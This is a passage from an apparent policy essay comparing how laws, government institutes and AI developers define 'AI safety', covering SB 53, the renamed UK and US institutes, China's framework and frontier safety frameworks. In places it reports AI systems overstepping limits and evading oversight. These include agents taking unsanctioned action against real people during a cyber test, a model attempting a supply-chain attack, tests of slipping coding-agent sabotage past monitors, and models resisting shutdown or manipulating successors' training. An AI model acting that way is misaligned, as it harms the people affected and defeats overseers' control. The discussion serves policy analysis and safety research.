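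Arnold and Llerena accept that compliance is a burden but argue that the threshold for each duty should depend on how demanding the duty is. An incident report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, a reason and a short description, so they would require one for a much wider range of events and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. This seems right for reporting, because a company can describe an AI agent's escape in an afternoon, while a full risk assessment may take months.

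Broader duties could also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. After the attack, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warns that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, but adds that the safeguards may still be necessary.

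The narrow definition also helped legislators reach agreement. The California Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 before its final amendments, and Anthropic supported the bill. SB 1047 had divided the industry, and eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject it, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Because three states use nearly the same definition, a developer can reuse much of one risk assessment in all of them.

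Critics of the veto think a lot was lost in reaching this agreement. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed the bill, said they did not regret their position, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

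### Small harms that never become one incident

Another objection is that the definition ignores the total loss across incidents. Suppose AI agents run a fraud without human supervision and steal $1,000 from each of two million people. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, and theft is on the list of causes. But if each theft is a separate incident, each causes a loss of only $1,000, and the fraud is not a catastrophic risk. A lawyer might persuade a court that the whole operation was one incident, but this would have been much easier under the earlier draft, which included the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

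Legislators have good reason to set some limit of this kind. A product with hundreds of millions of users may contribute to more than 50 deaths over several years even if it is fairly safe. If legislators added up all harms over any period, almost every popular product would meet the threshold, and the law would no longer single out catastrophes.

Many familiar safety laws address harm that adds up over many small incidents. At the signing of SB 315, Representative Daniel Didech, its sponsor in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. He said governments built safeguards for all three so that people could trust them. The comparison fits air travel, where one crash can kill hundreds, better than it fits cars. Road deaths mostly come one or two at a time, so a rule limited to crashes with more than 50 victims would miss nearly all of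 them.

Supporters of the state laws can reply that small harms belong in other statutes. Fraud is already a crime, and discrimination law still covers hiring. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as one law among several, but it depends on the other laws being strong enough. Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination less than two months before Illinois enacted SB 315. Restoring "course of conduct" to the definition would cover the two-million-victim fraud, but legislators would also have to add to the list of causes to cover the Grok images and the biased hiring advice.

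## Government safety institutes and the scope of their remits

California can fine a company that breaks SB 53, so its legislators had to define a catastrophe exactly. Government safety institutes can't fine companies. They test AI models, do research and advise officials, and a minister can change what they work on by announcing it in a speech. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The American government also dropped individual rights from its institute's stated remit. The British institute had published little on bias in the year before its name changed.

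### Two boundaries in the Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed at Bletchley Park on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In one paragraph, the declaration lists issues that governments need to address, including human rights, fairness, safety, bias mitigation and privacy, and calls all of them "critically important". Safety is a separate item in that list, as it is in NIST's framework.

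The Bletchley Declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, from deliberate misuse and from problems of control. It expresses special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI that amplifies disinformation, and it warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The text can fairly be read as supporting either a catastrophic-risk boundary or a harm-inclusive one. The signatories used the phrase "safety risks" only for the frontier, and their agenda for later cooperation covers only frontier risk, but the word "particular" could imply other safety risks elsewhere. The agenda is probably the better guide to what the governments meant to do together. They never defined AI safety, though, and a definition would have made agreement harder.

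### Bias in the British institute's first remit

The UK government left bias off the summit's agenda but put it in the remit of the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at the same time. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then set out four areas for early tests in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

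1. **Dual-use capabilities:** help with cybercrime, chemistry, biology, weapons or large disinformation campaigns.
2. **Societal impacts:** privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy.
3. **System safety and security:** how easily people can get around a model's safeguards.
4. **Loss of control:** a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

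The ten people who reduce bias in hiring advice would have fitted the second area, and the institute's own researchers did very similar work. To test whether a language model's career advice depended on a teenager's sex or parents' jobs, they made up profiles of teenagers and had the model play the teenager's friend and recommend a career (AI Safety Institute, 2024). One teenager liked French and history. When the profile gave this teenager affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 percent. The researchers chose career advice because bias there could plausibly affect what someone earns.

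They also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, using newer models. The pictures were better but the stereotypes persisted.

The institute presented this work at the summit as a demonstration and warned that the demonstrations were not robust evaluations. It also said that its next studies of societal impact would concentrate on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. In May 2024, the institute's *Fourth progress report* gave test results on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. That November, Ilott, the institute's director, and Leung, its chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models and concentrated on "the gravest of risks". They still listed "impacts on society" among the tests but did not mention bias. Given their roles, this is good evidence of the institute's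 priorities three months before its name changed. It is weaker evidence of everything the staff did, because the institute publishes only some of its results.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government wrote that the institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

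The Independent pointed out the tension between those two statements in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, which quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute among the worried experts. Kyle's claim is roughly right compared with late 2024, when bias had already faded from the institute's public work, but wrong compared with the 2023 remit. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, went further and said its focus had been on security "from the start", which is hard to reconcile with a founding paper that gave societal impacts a quarter of the list. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, more accurately described the old institute as having a partial focus on misinformation and bias.

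Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas. The government may have mentioned it to reassure critics who regard work on misinformation as censorship.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other work in his department would deal with bias instead, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The summit's organizers had used the same defence, which depends on the other work continuing. In July 2026 the government announced that it would split up DSIT. According to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute would go to the Cabinet Office, and policy on online safety and misinformation would go to the department for culture and media. The fact sheet does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge, so it is unclear which minister is now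 responsible for the work Kyle described.

His letter also shows that "security" covered more than protection from malicious people. Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would call that a safety problem, since nobody intends the harm. The institute still works on loss of control under its new name.

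The clearest change in the work was the addition of a criminal misuse team, which Kyle set up with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes one of the tests. Researchers wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests in many ways, gave them to various models, and had another language model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

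The institute says it gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to address. Its remit includes AI-assisted embezzlement, which usually harms one company and would not fit any definition of catastrophic risk discussed so far. It excludes biased career advice from a chatbot, although the harm could be more widespread if the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The size of the harm therefore does not explain the difference. The government seems to have chosen which harms to include by their kind, focusing on crime and national security.

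Funding only partly shifted to the new priorities after the institute was renamed. In October 2024 the institute had offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic AI safety". It kept this programme after the renaming but presented it differently, announcing 20 winners in April 2025 in a post titled "Strengthening AI resilience". The government also opened a new fund that had the same maximum grant and matched the new remit. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* called for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of AI systems.

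### What the British institute works on in late 2026

In November 2026, the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas on its website. It also has a chemical and biological team, which was still recruiting engineers and scientists through its *Expression of Interest* notice. The examples of work in the table come mostly from the institute's blog, and some posts match their areas only approximately.

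| Area | Example of published work |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | A joint assessment with the American centre of Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
| Chemistry and biology | Whether removing dangerous training data makes open protein models safer |
| Safeguards | An automated attack that gets past the best-defended systems |
| Alignment | Grants for 60 projects on making AI behave as people intend |
| Control | Attempts to get sabotage by coding agents past the systems that monitor them |
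| Autonomy | A benchmark of whether AI systems can copy themselves |
| Human influence | How the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user |
| Societal resilience | A plan for studying AI risks in real-world applications |

Criminal misuse is not among the seven examples, although the institute published a method for testing help with fraud and cybercrime in early 2026.

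The 2023 list included bias or discrimination, but neither the 2025 agenda's six risk domains nor the current list does. No post on the blog since February 2024 has the word "bias" in its title either, though this is weaker evidence because the post about the career advice experiment dealt with bias without using the word in its title.

Other social harms stayed within the institute's remit. It has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, and how much they raise productivity at work. A strict catastrophic-risk boundary would exclude most of this research. As of late 2026, the institute's scope includes misinformation, fraud and jobs, but not unfair treatment by a model.

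Loss of control has become a practical problem for the institute itself. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. In October it published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. That month the government asked the institute to help develop ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Straits Times article *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government also promised another £120 million, compared with a previous budget of £66 million a year.

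### The American institute and its successor

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the Bletchley summit. In its 2024 strategy, *The United States Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute: Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals*, the institute aimed to advance AI safety across a range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. Freedom from discrimination is an individual right, so the ten people arguably fell within that remit, although NIST's own definition of "safe" would have excluded them.

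In practice, the US institute worked mostly on security. In late 2024, it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The US institute's draft guidance for developers was about misuse, and it led a group of federal agencies that tested models for national security risks.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and its mission no longer included individual rights. It would also look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in other countries' AI systems, and oppose what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

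For tests of American models, this was mainly a change of name, since the old institute already tested for hacking and biological risks. But the government had changed its instructions to outside researchers a few months earlier. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for the institute's partners left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In the earlier agreement, the government had invited work on models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth. The change is direct evidence that the government wanted different work, though it does not show how many researchers were doing the old work or stopped.

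CAISI also addressed a social harm when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Besides performance and security, it measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Its work therefore covered bias in a model's political content but apparently not bias against job applicants. This was consistent with the White House's instruction two months earlier to remove misinformation and diversity from NIST's framework.

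CAISI's work in 2026 has been technical. It drafted guidance on automated tests and started an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI and the British institute also found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the latest American models, and that the British institute had since resumed its tests, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

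### Japan's ten criteria

Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and has kept the name. That September the institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which gives organizations ten things to check in a system built on a language model:

1. Control of toxic output
2. Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
3. Fairness and inclusion
4. High-risk and unintended use
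5. Privacy protection
6. Security
7. Explainability
8. Robustness
9. Data quality
10. Verifiability

The list resembles NIST's seven characteristics, but the Japanese institute calls the whole set "AI safety" instead of "trustworthy AI". The ten people do the same work under both, but they count as safety staff only under the Japanese guide.

None of the ten headings is about loss of control. However, the guide is for organizations that develop or provide ordinary applications, such as a customer service chatbot, and a firm that runs one has little reason to test whether the chatbot can copy itself to another server. The guide shows that the institute counts fairness as part of safety, but it is poor evidence that the institute excludes loss of control.

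### China's framework and the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" would be hard to express with it. A Chinese document about AI *anquan* may cover hacking, product faults and threats to public order without any sign that it combines two fields. The official English version of China's main framework uses "safety".

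Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies released version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025, with guidance from the national internet regulator. They sorted risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology, such as biased or unexplainable models, poor training data and insecure systems.
- **Application risks** come from how people use it, and include cyberattacks, harmful content, help with weapons and manipulation of opinion.
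- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. They include lost jobs, deeper social discrimination, emotional dependence on AI, and AI that escapes human control.

China's framework covers both fairness and loss of control, and it puts discrimination and escape from human control in the same class. It also includes preventing loss of control among its general principles, which version 1.0 did not. China thus gave more weight to a catastrophic risk while keeping the ordinary risks in the framework.

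This breadth makes countries harder to compare. Threats to political stability can also count as *anquan*, so a Chinese developer that filters criticism of the government could describe this as safety work. Few people elsewhere who think AI safety should cover all harms would want to include such filtering.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was published in May 2025, after more than 100 participants from governments, universities and companies met in Singapore in April. Written by contributors from China, the United States and several other countries, it covers only technical research on general-purpose AI. It divides that research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The section on assessment addresses loss of control separately, but the paper has no heading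 for bias.

The Consensus lists research problems on which rival countries could cooperate. Like the 2026 International AI Safety Report, it leaves out bias, but neither omission amounts to a definition of AI safety. Singapore's government uses "safety" more broadly than the Consensus might suggest. In late 2024, its media and technology regulator ran an "AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge", where people from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural bias in English and in their own languages.

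The table compares all these documents on the two harms that divide the boundaries most clearly.

| Document or remit | Fairness or bias | Loss of control | Both in one list of risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, in separate paragraphs |
| British institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British institute, late 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| American institute's mission, 2024 | Implied by "individual rights" | Not by name | No |
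| CAISI's mission, June 2025 | No | Not by name | No |
| Japanese institute's guide, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No heading | Yes | No |

### New names for the summits and the network

The Bletchley signatories expected "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used exactly that name. South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Ilott and Leung called the second AI Safety Summit. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

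The programmes changed along with the names, and safety went from being the whole agenda at the first meeting to a fraction of it at the fourth. In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals, but 16 companies also promised to identify and manage severe risks from their models. The French organizers had five themes, including jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and placed safety mainly under "trust in AI". India had seven themes, one of which was "safe and trusted AI".

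The AI summits came to cover more social and economic subjects, but under headings other than "safety", much as the OECD treats fairness separately. The term still did not include all harms from AI. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, and renamed its safety institute three days after the summit ended.

The network of national institutes has mostly just changed its name. Ilott and Leung wrote that ten bodies would first meet as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. By February 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members had jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats before the change, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for evaluations. The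 new name describes work they were already doing, and it suits the American member, which no longer calls itself a safety institute. Other members have not dropped the word "safety". The Australian AI Safety Institute, a newer body, signed an agreement to share research with the British institute in May 2026.

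## Developers' safety frameworks and the risks handled by other teams

AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Developers choose these risks themselves and can change the list without government approval. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave out bias and privacy loss, so work to reduce bias in hiring advice would fall outside all three frameworks. All three companies say they deal with other harms elsewhere.

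### What the three companies track

The latest texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI still used the framework on 1 September to classify its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

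| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold of their own | Under research | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that undermines human control | One threshold | Mostly under research | Tracked |
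| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Tracked, "exploratory" |
| Bias, privacy loss | No | No | No |

Anthropic sets two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic's main near-term example is a model inside an AI company that manipulates the training of its successors. The fourth concerns automated research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if, for example, its models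 could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The most surprising omission from Anthropic's thresholds is cyberattacks, which the EU's code and all three state laws name. The British and American institutes did test Anthropic's models for hacking in 2024, so a risk missing from a company's thresholds can still get attention.

OpenAI's framework has two tiers of risk. The first consists of tracked risks, for which OpenAI sets a "High" level of capability that requires safeguards before release and a "Critical" level that also requires them during development. The second consists of "research categories", which are risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready to track in this way. This second tier includes much of what other frameworks call loss of control, such as models that copy themselves, resist shutdown or sabotage their own safeguards.

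Google DeepMind moved slightly in the other direction in April 2026, when it added lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". So far, these apply only to weapons and to models that might undermine human control. They extend the framework to smaller harms, but not to new kinds of harm.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI has the most explicit criteria. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, severe, "net new" and either immediate or irremediable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a policy with much the same four conditions. OpenAI also requires the risk to be measurable, meaning that there are tests that closely track the potential for the harm, or that OpenAI can build them. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. To decide whether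 a harm is net new, it compares a model with the tools of, say, 2021.

OpenAI writes that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. OpenAI's financial threshold is hundreds of times the one in California's SB 53, so a disaster could count as a catastrophe under state law and still fall well short of what OpenAI calls "severe".

The criteria can also exclude enormous harms. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked risks to the research tier, although few outcomes are more severe. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that building a weapon also requires fissile material and specialized equipment. The tracked list is therefore better understood as a list of severe risks that OpenAI thinks it can test for and that AI might change than as a list of the outcomes the company considers worst.

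Anthropic has no such checklist in its policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, to refer to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It declines to adopt a statutory definition and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not in Anthropic's sense. The company leaves its criteria for choosing threats to its Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months.

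Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff consider a wide range of risks, judge which could be significant or severe, and identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. They then set a threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need for such a path to be possible. The framework gives no figure for severity, which leaves a lot to the company's discretion. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

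All three companies look for a plausible path to a very large harm, but they treat the speed and reversibility of that harm differently. OpenAI excludes risks that are both slow and reversible from its list. Anthropic includes irreversibility in its threshold for sabotage. Google DeepMind considers how quickly harm would develop when it decides how tightly to guard a model, which matters for manipulation.

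### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion risks on a scale from low to critical, as it did for cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. Maynard (2026) reports in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* that OpenAI removed persuasion from the list sixteen months later, saying that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

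OpenAI said it instead prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views or for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates influence operations, helps run C2PA, a body that develops technical standards for recording where content came from, and supported bills in Florida and California on the same subject.

The company did not say which criteria persuasion fails, but severity and reversibility are the most likely. If someone used a model to swing a national election, the harm might never count as severe, because it could happen without any deaths and no economist could put a convincing price on the damage. A campaign that persuaded millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic could kill thousands, which would count as severe. The harm might still not count as immediate or irremediable, because people would fall ill over weeks or months and health authorities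 would have time to answer the false claims. Measurability is also a problem. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot shifts someone's beliefs about trivia, but that is far from a test that closely tracks mass harm.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its new threshold for harmful manipulation as part of an effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. The company defines harmful manipulation as the misuse of a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios that the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

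Google DeepMind (2026) then described a study of this kind. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to a baseline without AI or to one of two conditions that differed in how explicit the steering was. They then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. The study assessed efficacy (whether manipulation worked) and propensity (how readily a model attempted it). The company said it did the research because AI is becoming part of everyday life and people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them.

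Google DeepMind considers manipulation less urgent than a biological weapon. It recommends only a moderate level of security for a model that crosses the manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. Almost the same considerations would exclude manipulation under OpenAI's rule that harm must be immediate or irremediable. The two companies may therefore agree on the facts, but Google DeepMind uses them to decide how strictly to protect a model, while OpenAI uses them to decide whether to track the risk at all.

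The law probably influenced both companies. The EU's code of practice made "harmful manipulation" a compulsory risk in July 2025, and Google, which had signed the code, added a risk with the same name to its framework in September. Google DeepMind did not cite the code as its reason, so the timing is only suggestive. The influence on OpenAI is clearer, because in May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices match the EU code and SB 53. According to OpenAI (2026), the document covers all four of the code's compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework does not include manipulation.

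### Where the other harms go

Anthropic assigns other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider "AI responsibility and safety practices". OpenAI writes that its safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention proportionate to their size. It links to research on the emotional effects of using its chatbot and on fairness in chatbots as examples of the wider work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version, already named bias, hallucination and misuse as part of the company's other safety work.

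At Anthropic, the ten people might research societal impacts, while at OpenAI they would fit in with the work on preventing bias in products. If a customer deliberately used the model to reject women, the staff who enforce the usage policy, called a trust and safety team at many technology companies, would handle the problem instead. Leaks of personal data and copyright disputes carry their own legal duties, so a developer's privacy staff and lawyers must deal with them whether or not its framework covers them.

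Anthropic and OpenAI both have narrow frameworks but use the word "safety" broadly. Anthropic calls its framework "only one part of our overall approach to safety", and OpenAI also describes work on lesser harms as safety work.

Some frameworks are broader. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasize risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes.

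### Sorting a system card

Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests and safeguards for a new model. Some of this material belongs to the developer's safety framework. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that the model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that it had done so and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy then in force would have required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

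That obligation suggests sorting the other results in a system card by whether a different result would have changed what the company had to do under its framework. Finding that a model could design a new pathogen would change what the company had to do. A test for biased hiring advice would count among the other harms, even if the same staff ran both tests, because finding such bias would not change what the framework requires.

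Which tests fall under a safety framework depends on the company. A test of hacking ability is a framework test at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it does not correspond to any of Anthropic's four thresholds. A test of persuasion is a framework test only at Google DeepMind. Comparing how many pages each company's system cards devote to its framework would partly measure these differences in scope.

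### Maynard's "orphan risks"

Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Because the documents are dated and archived, he could track which risks each company added, dropped or renamed. He uses "safety differential" to mean the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

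He found that acute, quantifiable risks appear across the documents. Less tractable risks, such as harmful manipulation, appear where the law requires companies to discuss them but are absent from most of the frameworks companies write voluntarily. He attributes the pattern to four filters: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A risk that these filters exclude may become an "orphan".

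Maynard's main example is OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, and the company's published texts support his account. He accepts that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion were real, but objects that they were discretionary. After OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, it no longer had published thresholds for the risk, a response it had committed to in advance, or a dated public record of how its thinking changed. An orphan risk in this sense can still have staff working on it.

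The evidence for the four filters is uneven. OpenAI lists measurability and severity among its criteria, and its decision on nuclear weapons illustrates measurability. None of the three companies discussed here lists auditability or competitive cost as a criterion. Anthropic does write openly about competition, but to explain why it can't promise certain safeguards alone, not how it chooses which risks to track. Auditability and competitive cost are plausible filters, but they are Maynard's interpretation of the companies' motives.

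The safety differential also misses risks that both regulators and companies leave out. It detects manipulation at OpenAI because regulators require companies to address that risk and OpenAI leaves it out. Biased hiring advice, however, is not on OpenAI's tracked list, among the EU code's compulsory risks or in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Comparing them therefore shows almost no gap, even though biased hiring advice may be more neglected than manipulation. The only partial exception is that the EU code requires developers to consider discrimination before deciding whether it is a systemic risk.

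The paper is a preprint about four companies, based on what they published. It can show that a company made no public commitment on a risk, but not how many people worked on that risk or how well.

Maynard also discloses that he spent two days developing an earlier version of the work with Anthropic's Fable 5, then rewrote it over three days without the model. He writes that Fable 5 contributed some ideas he might not have reached himself. This is a potential conflict of interest because Anthropic is one of the four companies under study, and readers cannot tell which ideas came from its model. The conflict matters little for the history of OpenAI's persuasion category, which readers can check against OpenAI's own documents, but more for the choice of four filters, which depends on judgment.

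### Neglect or division of labour

Critics can argue that a company with detailed rules for catastrophes and none for discrimination is neglecting discrimination. The companies reply, in effect, that different teams handle different harms. This division makes sense for discrimination because the frameworks rely on thresholds, which require a company to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Weak models discriminate too, so a developer can't wait for a certain level of capability before worrying about biased hiring advice. It needs to test every model, and threshold frameworks are poorly suited to that. The argument is weaker for manipulation, because Google DeepMind has written a threshold for it.

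Teams that divide the work can be held to very different standards. Anthropic names an officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy, including for giving it enough resources. Staff can report breaches anonymously, an outside reviewer checks compliance with the main procedures about once a year, and the company logs every change. The policy sets up nothing comparable for research on societal impacts, so an outsider would find it much harder to notice if that research shrank. The contrast is smaller than it looks, though, because Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public but "not hard commitments".

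The frameworks themselves can't settle the dispute, and neither can grades for them, such as those in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. Other public evidence could help:

- **Staff and spending by team, over several years.** If a company's catastrophic-risk staff grew from 20 to 200 while its bias team stayed at ten, the critics would have a stronger case, though the company could still argue that the larger risk deserved the growth.
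- **Repeated test results.** A company that runs the same bias test on every new model and publishes the scores is at least keeping watch, even if no framework requires it.
- **Decisions that cost something.** A delayed release or a withdrawn feature after a bad result on privacy or bias would show that the other teams have real influence.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion offers a more direct comparison, because the same company handled the same risk first inside its framework and then outside it. If OpenAI tested persuasion about as often and as thoroughly after April 2025 as before, the change was mostly administrative. If the tests stopped until the law required the company to address manipulation, the critics are right about this case. The studies OpenAI cited when it made the change all came before it, so they can't show whether the testing continued.

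Maynard reports that in its May 2026 document OpenAI described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks, which slightly favours the critics. However, Google DeepMind, which has kept manipulation in its framework since 2025, also calls its threshold exploratory and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. The state of the science may therefore explain OpenAI's slow progress at least as well as neglect does.

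## Arguments for a wide and for a narrow definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on bias and work on catastrophes belong to one field, AI safety, whose members should share conferences, funders and a voice in policy. They think a developer with an "ethics" team for bias and a "safety" team for catastrophes should merge the two. People who prefer a narrow definition think the problems differ too much to share a name, and that a harm from which humanity could never recover needs separate treatment.

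### What researchers profess and what they practise

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they call this definition the Safety Conception. They use a distinction from philosophy to explain why such an obvious-sounding definition needs a defence. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are applying, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they use the word. They think the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept of many safety researchers, but that the operative concept is narrower.

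Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. A 2022 guide by the researcher Sam Bowman uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, although AGI (artificial general intelligence) is only one kind of AI. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others describes "the AI safety problem" as a threat to human survival or to human control of the future. These selected examples are good evidence that prominent researchers use the narrow concept, but weak evidence of how many do.

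### The case for the Safety Conception

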